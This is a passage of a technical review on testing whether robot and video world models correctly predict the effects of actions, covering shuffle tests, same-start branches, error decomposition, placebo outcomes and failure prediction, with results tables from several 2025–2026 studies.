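A more demanding test uses recordings from a controller that responds differently to the same states. Suppose a second controller pushes the cart away from the centre, so that a = 0.5s + exploration. If the cart starts from the same positions, the states and the actions each have the same distribution as before, and only their pairing changes. The true model's error variance stays at 0.01, but the action-blind model's rises to 1.02 and the action-only model's to 3.89, so the test detects both faulty models.

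AnyGoal is a set of eight such tests for robot and navigation models. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent from Push-T has to reach a corner without touching the block. Nam and colleagues checked that the positions and actions in the new tasks, taken separately, fell within the range of the training data. A LeWorldModel-style predictor has therefore seen similar positions and actions, but not every combination of them. They also prove that a model that ignores actions can't be right on all these combinations if the actions make any difference.

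A model trained on Push-T planned poorly on Avoid-T, even though the new task needs only ordinary movement. To find out whether poor image encoding caused such failures, the researchers trained other predictors on the objects' exact positions. These predictors planned as well as before, or better, on new tasks with free movement, but worse on tasks that involved contact, where their prediction errors often rose 10- to 1,000-fold.

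A model can therefore fail this test even if it uses its actions, because it may not predict what happens when a familiar push meets a block at a new angle. A passing prediction score can also be misleading. On a new route through a two-room environment, prediction errors fell for all the model families, but planning with the image-based models got worse.

### Training without actions

A team can also train a second model without the actions and compare the two. For the cart, the best model without actions has an error variance of 0.02 and the true model has 0.01, so using the actions halves the error variance. This comparison measures the actual benefit of the actions, which the shuffle exaggerates. It also shows that the action-only model, with an error variance of 0.05, predicts worse than the best model without actions.

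The second model needs the same data, size and training time, and it is best to train several of each, since the difference may be small. If the state fully determines the action in the recordings, even the true model will predict no better with the action than without it, and retraining on the same recordings won't help. Scardecchia and Yang replaced the action with a blank in 10 percent of the training examples, so the same network can predict with or without it. Comparing those predictions could approximate the test without training a second model. But a network that spends only a tenth of its training on blank actions may predict worse without actions than one trained entirely without them, which would make the actions look more useful than they are.

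In *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory*, Malato and Hautamäki (2025) made a similar comparison with a video game predictor whose dynamics need no training. The predictor finds stored frames that resemble the current one and uses what followed them as its prediction. They tested three versions of the search, with and without requiring the stored action to match the current one. Matching the action never lowered the error in the latents, and in two versions it raised it over long rollouts.

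Requiring the same action leaves fewer frames to choose from, so the best match may look less like the present scene. Because the comparison changed both the information and the amount of usable data, it doesn't show that steering has no effect in a racing game. To avoid this problem, a retrained model needs the same recordings as the original.

### Recovering the action from the prediction

If a model predicts the effect of an action, someone should be able to work out the action from the prediction. For the cart, subtracting the current position from the true model's prediction gives exactly a. But for the action-blind model, the same subtraction gives −0.5s, which matches the recorded actions with an R² of 0.96. The action-blind model passes this test because the controller's actions are easy to predict from the state.

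The remedy is to combine recovery with a shuffle. The evaluator gives the model an action from an unrelated recording, then tries to recover that action from the model's prediction. The action-blind model now scores zero. The action-only model still passes despite its wrong prediction, because a decoder can learn to turn −0.92a back into a.

In three video games, Gan and colleagues searched for the sequence of key presses whose rollout came closest to a real future frame, and compared it with the keys the player had used. They also tested a model that guesses the keys directly from the video. In the table, "all keys" is the share of 14 controls that each method got right, and "pressed keys" is the same share for only the controls the player was pressing.

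| Game | Method | All keys | Pressed keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Strike 2 | Direct guess | 0.913 | 0.000 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.703 | 0.363 |
| | ActSWM | 0.743 | 0.389 |
| Grand Theft Auto V | Direct guess | 0.709 | 0.000 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.684 | 0.050 |
| | ActSWM | 0.662 | 0.761 |
| Apex Legends | Direct guess | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.639 | 0.576 |
| | ActSWM | 0.721 | 0.269 |

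The direct method has the highest overall accuracy in every game even though it identifies no pressed keys, because most keys are up most of the time. The score for pressed keys reveals this failure, but a method that marked every key as pressed would get a perfect 1, so a tester needs both scores. By these measures, ActSWM is not consistently better than LeWorldModel. It recovered far more of the pressed keys than LeWorldModel in Grand Theft Auto V, but fewer than half as many in Apex Legends. The test used only 15 short clips per game.

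Recovering the action can also fail when the model uses its actions correctly, because two different actions may have the same effect. For example, a player facing a wall stays in place whether they press forward or stand still, so no method could use the outcome to tell which action was taken.

### Reading the action is not enough

Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, point out a limit of every shuffle. Swapping the actions destroys the information in them, so a higher error shows that the model was using the actions. It does not show that the model would make the same prediction if the same command were written in a different form.

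A robot's software can write a movement as a target for each joint or as a change from the joint's current position. Either form can be computed from the other if the current position is known. Karim and Chlon trained a predictor on targets, using recordings of a two-armed robot opening a cabinet, and tested how often it could identify which of 32 action sequences led to a given future. It was right 53.1 percent of the time. When they wrote the same sequences as changes, it was right 15.4 percent of the time. Guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time.

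The cart has the same problem. The true model passed every test above, but if a planner sends it the target position s + a instead of the action a, the model adds the current position a second time, and its error variance rises from 0.01 to 1.01.

Karim and Chlon acknowledge that training on one form and testing on the other changes the data. A model that will only receive one form does not need to handle both. But it is easy to mismatch a planner and its world model, and a shuffle run with the original recordings would not reveal the mistake. Training on both forms raised the score on the unfamiliar one to 40.1 percent, but the score on the original fell to 44.3 percent.

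The action-only model's error is more dangerous because it is in the predicted effect of the action itself. If a safety filter used this model when the cart was near the right-hand end of the track, it would look for an action predicted to move the cart left, and that action would push the cart right, off the end. The direct way to detect the error is to compare the model's predictions with same-start branches, which are real futures produced by taking different actions from one exact state.

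## Checking that the predicted effects of actions are right

A planner that compares two pushes must predict how their results will differ. A recording rarely shows this difference, because it includes only the push that someone made. In a simulator, the tester can return to the same moment and make the other push.

### Branching from one exact state

The procedure for same-start branches is as follows:

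1. Save the complete state of the simulator, including velocities, contacts and random seeds. Two scenes that look identical can develop differently if an object is already moving in one of them. If the model uses earlier frames or actions, save those too.
2. Restore the state and run the same actions twice. The two futures should match. Any difference between them is noise that will also affect the later comparisons.
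3. Choose several action sequences before seeing any predictions. Include some that the planner would consider and some unlike those in the recordings.
4. Execute each sequence from the restored state, and have the model predict each outcome from the same starting observations.
5. For each pair of sequences, subtract one real outcome from the other, do the same with the predictions, and compare the two differences.
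6. Repeat from many starting states, and base the confidence intervals on whole starts.

The subtraction in step 5 removes any error that is the same for both actions. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, build a score on this idea. They slightly change the first action of a sequence and measure the real change in the outcome, Δ, and the predicted change, Δ̂:

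action error = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

The score for a whole test is an average that gives more weight to larger real changes. A perfect model scores 0, a model that ignores the change scores 1, and a model that does worse than ignoring it scores above 1. The cart models from the previous section are useful positive controls. The action-blind model scores 1, and the one with the wrong sign scores 1.92.

Gaggar and colleagues retrained the predictor of TD-MPC2, a world model for robot control, on different sets of 100,000 interactions. One set contained an expert's actions, and another the expert's actions with random noise added. They tested each version on two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg, with 34,400 small changes of action per task. In the table, state error is the ordinary error in predicted positions.

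| Task and steps ahead | State error, expert data | State error, noisy data | Action error, expert data | Action error, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 1 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Push, 5 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Push, 10 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Peg, 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Peg, 5 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Peg, 10 | 0.342 | 0.254 | 2.23 | 1.43 |

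When predicting one step ahead on the peg task, the two versions have the same state error but clearly different action errors, so state error can't be used as a substitute for action error. Gaggar and colleagues argue that designers will often have to accept more of one error to reduce the other. For example, a warehouse arm that repeats one movement needs accurate positions, while an underwater robot depends more on accurate predictions of what its actions do. This may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it, because in five of the six rows one version is at least as good as the other on both measures. Each version is better on one measure only when predicting ten steps ahead on the pushing task.

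Part of each score comes from errors in the linear probe that the researchers used to convert latents into positions. When they gave the probe the latents of the real outcomes, the action error one step ahead was still 0.58 for pushing and 0.30 for the peg. The expert-trained model's 0.76 on pushing is therefore much closer to the best attainable score than it looks. A team that uses a probe in this way should report the probe's error on real outcomes next to the model's score.

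### Splitting the error into two parts

When there are many branches, it helps to separate the error that all the actions share from the error that depends on the action. Suppose the tester runs K action sequences from one start. Let zⱼ be the latent of the real outcome of sequence j, pⱼ the prediction, and eⱼ = pⱼ − zⱼ the error. If ē is the average of the K errors, each error is ē plus a deviation, eⱼ − ē. Squaring and averaging gives

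average of ‖eⱼ‖² = ‖ē‖² + average of ‖eⱼ − ē‖²

There is no cross term because the deviations add up to zero. The first term on the right is the shared error and the second is the action-specific error.

Suppose a planner has to choose the push that brings a cup closer to a mark 10 cm to its right. The table gives final positions in centimetres to the right of the start. The model's errors are 5 and 1, which average 3, so the shared error is 3² = 9. Each error is 2 away from that average, so the action-specific error is 2² = 4, and the total is 13.

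| | After a left push | After a right push | Squared error | Push chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | −1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Prediction | 4 | 2 | 13 | Left |
| Prediction with shared error corrected | 1 | −1 | 4 | Left |
| Prediction with action-specific error corrected | 2 | 4 | 9 | Right |

Correcting the shared error removes most of the total, but the planner still chooses the wrong push. Correcting the smaller part fixes the choice.

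Shared error can also cause a wrong choice. If the mark were only 1 cm to the right and the model predicted 2 and 4, the planner would choose the left push, and correcting the shared error would fix that. In a latent space with many dimensions, if the planner ranks actions by squared distance to the goal, a shared error changes the ranking only if it has a component along the differences between the predictions.

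### Which part matters for decisions

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* compares the two corrections on four model families and the four tasks from its collapse experiment. PLDM, PreJEPA and DINO-WM predict latents directly, and the last two use features from a separately trained image model. DreamerV3 keeps a running memory of the scene. The researchers used 256 new starting states per task. At each starting state, every model scored the same 300 action sequences, taken from the final round of LeWorldModel's planning search.

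The researchers then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time, either the shared error or the action-specific error. The shared error was clearly larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. After each correction, they measured how well the costs ranked the 300 candidates by physical distance from the goal, and how close the 30 lowest-cost candidates really came to it. The next table shows whether correcting the action-specific error was clearly better than correcting the shared error on both measures, one or neither.

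| Model | PushT | TwoRoom | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | One | One | One | Neither |
| PreJEPA | Both | Both | Both | One |
| DINO-WM | Both (neither error clearly larger) | Neither | Both | Neither |
| DreamerV3 | Both | Both | Neither (action-specific error larger) | Neither |

In six combinations (the cells marked "Both", apart from DINO-WM on PushT), correcting the smaller part of the error gave better decisions on both measures. The correlation between predicted cost and physical distance was higher by 0.14 to 0.29. For PreJEPA on Reacher, the arm's worse-placed joint ended about two degrees closer to its target, averaged over the 30 chosen candidates. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16 combinations.

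DINO-WM on Reacher was an extreme case in an earlier sample of 64 starts per task. Correcting the shared error removed 92 percent of the squared error but raised the correlation only from 0.633 to 0.635. Correcting the other 8 percent raised it to 0.836.

The comparison is not quite fair because correcting the shared error gives the model one true vector per start, while correcting the action-specific error gives it one for each of the 300 candidates. The second correction might help more simply because it contains more information. Neither correction could be used on a working robot, since both require knowing the future.

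The size of the two parts also depends on the candidates. Candidates from the last round of a planning search tend to be similar, which makes the shared part larger. When the researchers used four branches per start that were more varied, the action-specific part was the larger one in 15 of 16 combinations. A team should therefore calculate the split on the kind of candidates its own planner will compare.

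A separate study in the same paper favoured the opposite repair. It used LeWorldModel, 64 starts per task, and an extra step in which the simulator executed the average of the 30 chosen action sequences. Correcting the shared error gave better results on PushT and Reacher but made no clear difference on TwoRoom or Cube. The averaging can't have created the preference on PushT and Reacher, because the estimates already favoured the shared correction before that step. The two studies also differ in their models and starting states, and the paper does not identify which difference matters. It did find that the direction of the shared error does not explain the six reversals. For now, a team can't use results from another team's model to decide which part to repair.

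Correcting the predictions also won't help if the encoder puts the real outcomes in the wrong order. When the researchers gave LeWorldModel the latents of the real outcomes, the rank correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT and from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher. On Cube it rose only from 0.020 to 0.033, so better predictions alone would hardly improve its planning there.

### The size and direction of an effect

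Shuffling the actions raised every model's error, so all the models in the study used their actions. The smallest rise was 34 percent, for DreamerV3 on PushT. But same-start branches, which compare different actions from the same starting state, showed that a model can use its actions and still predict their effects wrongly. Five steps ahead, DreamerV3's predicted differences between actions were almost exactly the right size on average, but their cosine similarity to the real differences was only 0.33. The squared error in the differences was 1.34 times what it would have been if the model had predicted no difference at all. PLDM did much better on TwoRoom, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and a relative error of 0.07.

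A model can improve a poor score without learning anything about direction. If g is the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and c is the cosine similarity, then

relative squared error = 1 + g² − 2gc

For a fixed positive c, the error is lowest when g equals c. DreamerV3 could therefore cut its error from 1.34 to 0.89 by shrinking every predicted difference to a third of its size. When the researchers trained LeWorldModel further on PushT with squared error, the relative size of its predicted differences twenty steps ahead fell from 0.71 to 0.25, with no clear improvement in direction. Such shrinkage would be bad for a safety filter, because it would bring the predicted danger of a reckless action closer to that of a careful one. Testers should therefore report size and direction separately.

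### Actions unlike the expert's

Robots in training make movements that no expert would, and a planner considers many more such movements. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEcho, a benchmark for such cases. It contains 1,750 action sequences for 50 simulated two-armed tasks. These include expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different start, slightly altered expert actions, actions from a learned policy, and sequences drawn from everything the robot can physically do. The simulator executes each sequence to produce the true video, including any failures.

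Chen and colleagues tested six video models trained on expert demonstrations. A separate network estimated the path of the robot's hands from each video. The error in this path was 10 to 35 mm higher for actions unlike the expert's than for the expert's own. The share of videos with visible faults, such as an arm that blurred or vanished, was also 3 to 7 percentage points higher.

Training on a wider range of actions reduced the error for all six models. On a smaller set of ten tasks, it reduced the path error of the researchers' own base model by 35 percent, even though the videos' PSNR got slightly worse. Three other measures of video quality improved, but a team that relied on PSNR alone would have chosen the model with the larger path error.

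Co, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSimProbe*, tested six models on more than 18,000 cases from three robot simulators. Four of the five parts of their benchmark measure how well the models reproduce movement and its effects:

| What the testers varied | Main result |
|---|---|
| Small changes to a successful action sequence | Models responded to the changes, but often too weakly |
| Action sequences borrowed from another task | Accuracy fell as the movements became less typical of the scene |
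| Who or what produced the actions | Scores were 11 to 16 points higher for well-trained policies than for early, clumsy ones |
| The kind of contact, such as tapping or shaking | Models reproduced taps in 41 to 57 percent of cases and shaking in at most 1.2 percent |

A case study on stacking cubes shows why weak responses matter. In the simulator, stacking began to fail consistently once the change to the actions reached 0.05. In the model LingBot-VA, this happened only at 0.374, and in Cosmos-3-Nano only at 1.78. Anyone using these models to find unsafe variations of a movement would miss every failure between the simulator's threshold and the model's.

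The scoring method can also hide the problem. Co and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether the robot in each video had followed its actions. On unfamiliar actions, the model answered yes 92 percent of the time, while people answered yes 42 percent of the time. A network that recovers actions from video was also unreliable. Its error on correct simulator videos was 3 to 6 times higher for unfamiliar actions than for expert ones.

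WorldEcho relies on a related network to recover the path of the hands, so the same problem could affect it. Chen and colleagues did check their network on all 1,750 true videos and found an average position error of 3.3 mm, well below the increases they report. The network may still do worse on distorted videos than on clean ones.

### What an action cannot change

To test a world model on a placebo outcome, such as the position of the earlier box beyond the arm's reach, the tester gives the model two different actions from the same start. The two predictions for that outcome should be the same, so the tester can check them without executing either action.

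The remaining part of WorldSimProbe applies this idea to objects that the robot does not touch. Co and colleagues arranged scenes in which an arm moves near an object, and confirmed in the simulator that the two never make contact. They then tracked the object in the generated video. A model passes if the object stays in place and the arm moves. Without the second condition, a model that produced a still image would get a perfect score.

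The models passed 75 percent of the time when the object was just an extra one in the scene, 55 percent when the arm passed close to it, and only 39 percent when the scene looked like contact but the testers had removed the command that would cause contact. These results illustrate the shared-bias condition from epidemiology. A distant object is a weak control for a model that has learned to associate closeness with contact, because it lacks that misleading cue.

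Results also vary between simulators. Ctrl-World, one of the better models, passed 77.5 percent of these tests in the LIBERO simulator but 49.9 percent in ManiSkill. A newer model, *PrimeSim* (2026), reached 85.7 percent in LIBERO.

*Beyond Simulation*, a driving study by Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), comes close to a placebo test. Learned traffic simulators usually control every vehicle in a scene. The researchers instead made one car repeat its recorded path, choosing the car whose driving a developer would want to train. They compared the realism of the other vehicles before and after this change in 4,393 recorded scenes. With the simulator TrafficBots V1.5, realism fell by more than 0.05 in 14 percent of scenes and rose by more than 0.05 in 11 percent. At the time, 0.05 was the gap between this simulator and the leading one. In one scene, the car stopped for a yellow light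 and the vehicle behind drove into it, so a driving policy trained there could learn not to stop at yellow lights.

This is not a strict placebo test, because other drivers should react to the car in front of them. But the recording shows how they behaved when the car took this path, so a good simulator should not become less realistic. A strict test could include only vehicles that the car can't influence, such as those beyond a solid barrier. The simulator also produces random futures, so some scores would change even if the car behaved the same way. Running the unaltered simulation twice would show how much of the change is random.

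### The same command in another notation

The wording of a command should also make no difference. As described earlier, Karim and Chlon's model chose the correct action far less often when they rewrote target positions as changes from the current position. The rewriting works as a placebo exposure because the robot would do the same thing in both cases.

Karim and Chlon also tested how well the predictions could pick out the true future from 384 candidates. On two datasets from two-armed robots, the average rank of the true future worsened from 6 to 62 on one and from 4 to 53 on the other. On PushT it worsened from 66 to 170, and the two predictions for the same movement were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07.

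The control is valid only if both versions contain the same information. Karim and Chlon checked this by reconstructing each version from the other. The R² was 0.757 using the commands alone, which suggests that rewriting loses information, but 0.996 when the robot's current position was added. The second figure is the relevant one because the model also receives that position. Switching between two cameras failed a similar check because one camera gave much better predictions than the other, so a change in predictions after switching does not necessarily indicate a fault in the model.

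Training on both notations mostly fixed the problem for the robot in the cabinet task, though the two predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.78 on the worst examples. Adding a penalty for disagreement raised this to 0.995 but lowered the share of correct choices in the original notation by about three percentage points. Training on both notations did not fix the problem in PushT.

An action-blind model passes both this test and the placebo-outcome test, because its predictions never depend on the action. Neither result means much until the model has also passed a test in which the action should change the prediction.

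### Is task success enough?

Some researchers object that these checks don't matter if the robot does its job. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* describes the decision-centred position of Yu and colleagues (2026), which separates how well a model predicts from how useful it is. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to distrust ordinary prediction scores.

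Suppose a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted score, where lower is better, and every prediction is within g of the true score. The chosen plan can then be at most 2g worse than the best plan. It was predicted to be at least as good as the best plan, but it may be up to g worse than predicted, and the best plan may be up to g better than predicted. For example, if the score is distance from the goal and every prediction is within 2 cm, the chosen plan ends at most 4 cm farther from the goal than the best plan would.

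A low average error on recordings gives no such guarantee, because the planner also considers actions that the recordings don't contain. It can make a serious mistake if the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for just one bad plan. In You and colleagues' experiments, success varied by 14 percentage points between training runs, and one-step prediction error did not distinguish the better runs from the worse ones.

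This is a good argument against choosing models by average prediction error, but it supports testing the effects of actions. The quantity g is the largest error in the predicted results of the candidate plans, and same-start branches can estimate such errors directly.

Task success can also come from parts of the system other than the world model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared the rewards agents earned with the accuracy of their rollouts, measured as the share of variation in the real latents that the predictions explained. The table shows some of their results for swinging up a pole on a moving cart.

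| Model and input | Reward | Accuracy 30 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, exact positions and velocities | 878 | 83.4% |
| TD-MPC2, one camera frame and exact velocities | 865 | 5.0% |
| LeWorldModel, exact positions and velocities | 757 | 99.9% |
| LeWorldModel, one camera frame and exact velocities | 195 | 94.4% |

The second agent earned almost as much reward as the first, even though its long-range predictions were nearly useless. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and accuracy had no clear relationship across tasks (rank correlation −0.11). TD-MPC2 also learns a policy and an estimate of future reward, which can make up for a poor world model. When the researchers removed both and planned with the world model alone, versions with accurate rollouts did as well as before, but camera-based versions with inaccurate rollouts did much worse on two of the three tasks.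 LeWorldModel's low reward in the last row instead comes from planning only 30 steps ahead, which is too few to cover the whole swing.

Task success is the right measure if a team only wants one controller to do one task under the conditions it tested. But a safety filter must predict what would happen if the robot took an action that a good controller avoids, and a record of successes contains few such actions. Co and colleagues trained three policies for one task, each on videos from a different world model. The policies succeeded 78 to 86 percent of the time on standard trajectories, but 53, 34 and 21 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones.

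Predicting the effects of actions more accurately does not necessarily improve task success, however. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, a training method that reduced the action-specific error on Reacher by 8 percent changed planning success by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. Chen and colleagues report that policies trained with their improved world model succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often on four real-robot tasks than policies trained with Ctrl-World. But each figure comes from only 25 trials, and the two world models differed in design and training data. Chen and colleagues also point out that generated videos can help a policy through visual variety alone, even if the actions in them have the wrong effects.

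### When no simulator can restore the state

Gaggar and colleagues acknowledge that their test works only in simulation because it needs exact resets. Nobody can make the coffee in a real cup move in exactly the same way twice, and many robots have no simulator accurate enough to trust. A team can still run several weaker tests.

Placebo outcomes and rewritten commands need no reset, because the correct difference is known to be zero, but they cannot show whether a real effect has the right size or direction. The accuracy measure used by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider needs only recordings, and theirs came from a controller that moved at random, so the actions were varied. But the measure combines shared and action-specific error, so a model can score well mainly by predicting what all actions have in common.

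Random assignment can reveal the direction of an effect. The robot begins from a set of similar starts and makes a small push left or right according to a coin toss. The two groups will be alike on average, so the difference in their average movement estimates the effect of the push's direction. The tester then gives the model both pushes at every start and compares its average predicted difference with the measured one. For the cart from the previous section, ten pushes of 0.2 in each direction would measure the true difference of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.045. The model with the wrong sign predicts −0.37, so these twenty pushes would be enough to detect the error.

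Errors can cancel out in an average. For example, the predicted effect may be too large for full cups and too small for empty ones, so the team should check each group separately. The team can also use guides or clamps to place objects in nearly the same position each time, and repeat one push several times to measure the remaining variation.

None of this helps with actions that are too dangerous to try. The team can test them with dummies, soft objects or low speeds, but it then has to justify applying the results to real conditions. If it can't, it should not let a safety filter approve such actions based on the model's predictions.

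## Checking that a model can predict failure

A safety filter has to recognise actions that end badly, but robot recordings contain few of them because researchers train mostly on successful demonstrations. A model trained on such data can learn to predict success whatever the robot does. A filter built on that model would approve every action and could still look accurate.

### The always-safe baseline

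Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 episodes. A model that always predicts "safe" is right 980 times, so its accuracy is 98 percent. Its recall, the share of failures it catches, is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every failure the same score as every success and each tie counts as half.

A detector that catches 14 of the 20 failures and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the successes is right in 14 + 882 = 896 episodes, or 89.6 percent. Someone choosing by accuracy would reject this detector and keep the model that catches no failures.

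A balanced test makes a constant answer easier to spot. In one part of *ScratchWorld* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can work out the results of executable programs, half of the 120 cases contained an event that the models had to detect. The models reported an event in only 1.4 percent of cases, so they did little better than always answering "no event", which scores 50 percent.

### How a model becomes too optimistic

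*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures optimism bias, its term for the tendency to predict success after a bad action. It alters working actions so that they should fail, for instance by weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early, and checks whether the generated video still shows success. After one model, DreamDojo-2B, was trained further on successful demonstrations, the share of tasks it completed with good actions rose from 14 to 92 percent, but the share of bad actions after which it showed a failure fell from 48.7 to 23.1 percent.

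The 48.7 percent probably overstates how well the original model predicts failure. A model that rarely predicts success even after good actions will also predict failure after bad ones, without having learned why those actions fail.

Driving data has a similar gap. Human drivers avoid crashing in most dangerous situations, so recordings of these situations nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test of two driving models on footage from the last two seconds before real accidents. The models often generated a future with no collision.

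A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations can still predict realistic failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows examples, such as an arm stopping short of its target. The direction of the error also varies. Ctrl-World underestimated policies' success on a real arm but overestimated it in the simulator tests of *GroundedDream* (2026), especially for weak policies. A team therefore has to measure the bias on its own tasks.

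### Paired actions with different outcomes

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a model failure-insensitive if its predictions do not distinguish between successful and failed actions that begin from the same state. Both an optimistic model and one that predicts failure for everything can have this fault.

The researchers built pairs of actions by altering successful demonstrations from a chosen moment onward, with varying severity, and running each altered version in a simulator. Some versions failed and others still succeeded. The researchers then tested Cosmos Policy, a robot model that predicts a value for each action sequence, with higher values for better expected results. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, its average value was 0.601 for 484 failures and 0.603 for the matching successes.

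They then fine-tuned the model on its original data plus 242 other verified failures and 580 altered versions that had succeeded. A comparison model received the same number of training steps on the original data alone. In the table, a value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success.

| Tasks | Training data | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
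| LIBERO-Goal | Original | 80% | 31% | 0.495 |
| | With altered actions | 30% | 38% | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Original | 64% | 36% | 0.522 |
| | With altered actions | 48% | 35% | 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | Original | 54% | 57% | 0.466 |
| | With altered actions | 37% | 59% | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | Original | 3% | 99% | 0.483 |
| | With altered actions | 3% | 99% | 0.493 |

All the altered actions in training came from LIBERO-Goal, so the gains on Spatial and Object are evidence of some transfer. On LIBERO-10, the model's optimism is near zero only because it predicts failure for nearly every episode, including successful ones. The 30 percent on LIBERO-Goal comes from the best of four training runs, and the other three gave 38 to 43 percent.

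The gains depended on the kind of failure. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip but stayed near 0.5 for a shaking contact. For a tilted wrist it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms on harmless tilts also rose, from 35 to 68 percent. The model may have partly learned to treat any tilt as a failure.

Wrong labels can make a repair look better than it is. In another experiment, the researchers labelled every altered action as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model predicted success for only 10 percent of its training failures, compared with 17 percent for the correctly labelled model. But its average value for successful actions was only 0.147, so it had mostly learned to predict failure whether or not an action succeeded.

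The average value gap between good and bad actions also varied with the source of the failures. With 140 distinct failures of each kind, the gap was 0.124 for altered demonstrations and 0.014 for failures from the robot's own attempts. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of failures, so their shared starting points may not be the only reason for the difference.

#### Better prediction without better control

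In a second simulator, RoboCasa, Xu and colleagues measured recall three quarters of the way through each episode, at a 10 percent false-alarm rate. Recall rose from 53 to 70 percent, or from about 49 to 64 of the 92 failures. These episodes were in the training data, so the result does not show how well the model would do on new ones. On 225 episodes kept out of training, the best version raised AUROC from 0.634 to 0.839.

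That version completed 51 of 60 attempts to open a drawer or close doors, compared with 58 for the released model. Choosing among candidate actions by their predicted value had no statistically established benefit either. The researchers therefore claim an improvement in prediction but not in control.

Ctrl-World was also tested on a real arm moving a cup. When trained only on successes, it produced success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failed action sequences. When the training included failures, that number fell to 10. This measure compares each prediction with recordings of both outcomes, so a robot could not use it while working. It also overstates how often the model wrongly predicts success. In a smaller comparison, it counted 13 of 15 predictions as success-like before failures were added to the training, while most human raters saw success in 8. After failures were added, the measure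 counted 6 and most raters saw success in none.

### An alarm that only reads the clock

While a robot is running, it is impossible to tell when an episode is three quarters complete, because its end time is not yet known. If failed episodes last longer, they also reach that point later, so elapsed time alone may separate failures from successes.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested an alarm that uses only the number of elapsed steps. In the PushT recordings, failed attempts run to a limit of 38 steps, while successful ones stop at success. The alarm had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a published failure detector. In 816 new episodes with another robot policy, changing only the rule for ending an episode raised the alarm's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

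Elapsed time is legitimate evidence that something has gone wrong, but it often comes late. When Li and colleagues used a score that rewards early detection, elapsed time did not clearly beat FIPER on any of five tasks.

The remedy is to compare episodes at the same step, using only those still running. In one set of tests in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of planning steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Four detectors limited to the first five planning steps, which every episode reached, had AUROCs between 0.444 and 0.629.

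A clock baseline is particularly important when a detector judges an episode by its highest failure score, because a longer episode has more chances to produce a high score. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) judges episodes this way.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

A filter can also miss failures because the model lacks information. Kim and colleagues distinguish two such faults in the wax and rice experiments described earlier. In an estimation gap, the latent does not show whether the situation is unsafe now, as with the wax's temperature. In a prediction gap, the latent shows a failure once it happens but not beforehand, as with the opaque bottle of rice.

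To find estimation gaps, they use mutual information, which measures how much an encoded observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about failure without the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains with it. Their difference divided by H(Y) is the share of uncertainty removed, from 0 to 1. With 20 failures in 1,000 episodes, H(Y) is 0.141 bits. A probe that always predicts a 2 percent chance of failure removes none of that uncertainty, so it scores 0, even though treating every episode as safe would be 98 percent accurate.

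| Sensors | Wax: uncertainty removed | Rice: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The camera's low score on the wax indicates an estimation gap, but a low score can also mean that the linear probe missed information in the latent, because the method gives only a lower bound. On the rice, the camera's high score shows that its images reveal current spills, so finding a prediction gap requires rollouts. The gap did not show in the rice models' overall scores, which were nearly equal, but when their 16-step forecasts disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75 percent of the time.

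An estimation gap can even make a filter choose a dangerous action. In a simulation, a vehicle heated up inside a hot zone, but an ordinary camera showed the damage only after the vehicle left. The camera-only filter kept the vehicle in the zone, where it overheated without looking burnt. With infrared images as well, the filter drove the vehicle out in time.

#### What the repairs changed

Training the camera-only wax model to reconstruct infrared images fixed the failure to lift the pan and raised the F1 score of the model's forecasts from 0.899 to 0.943. It did not increase the share of uncertainty removed, which was 0.15, against 0.22 before. The filter had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still could not infer the wax's temperature, which would explain why it often intervened too early.

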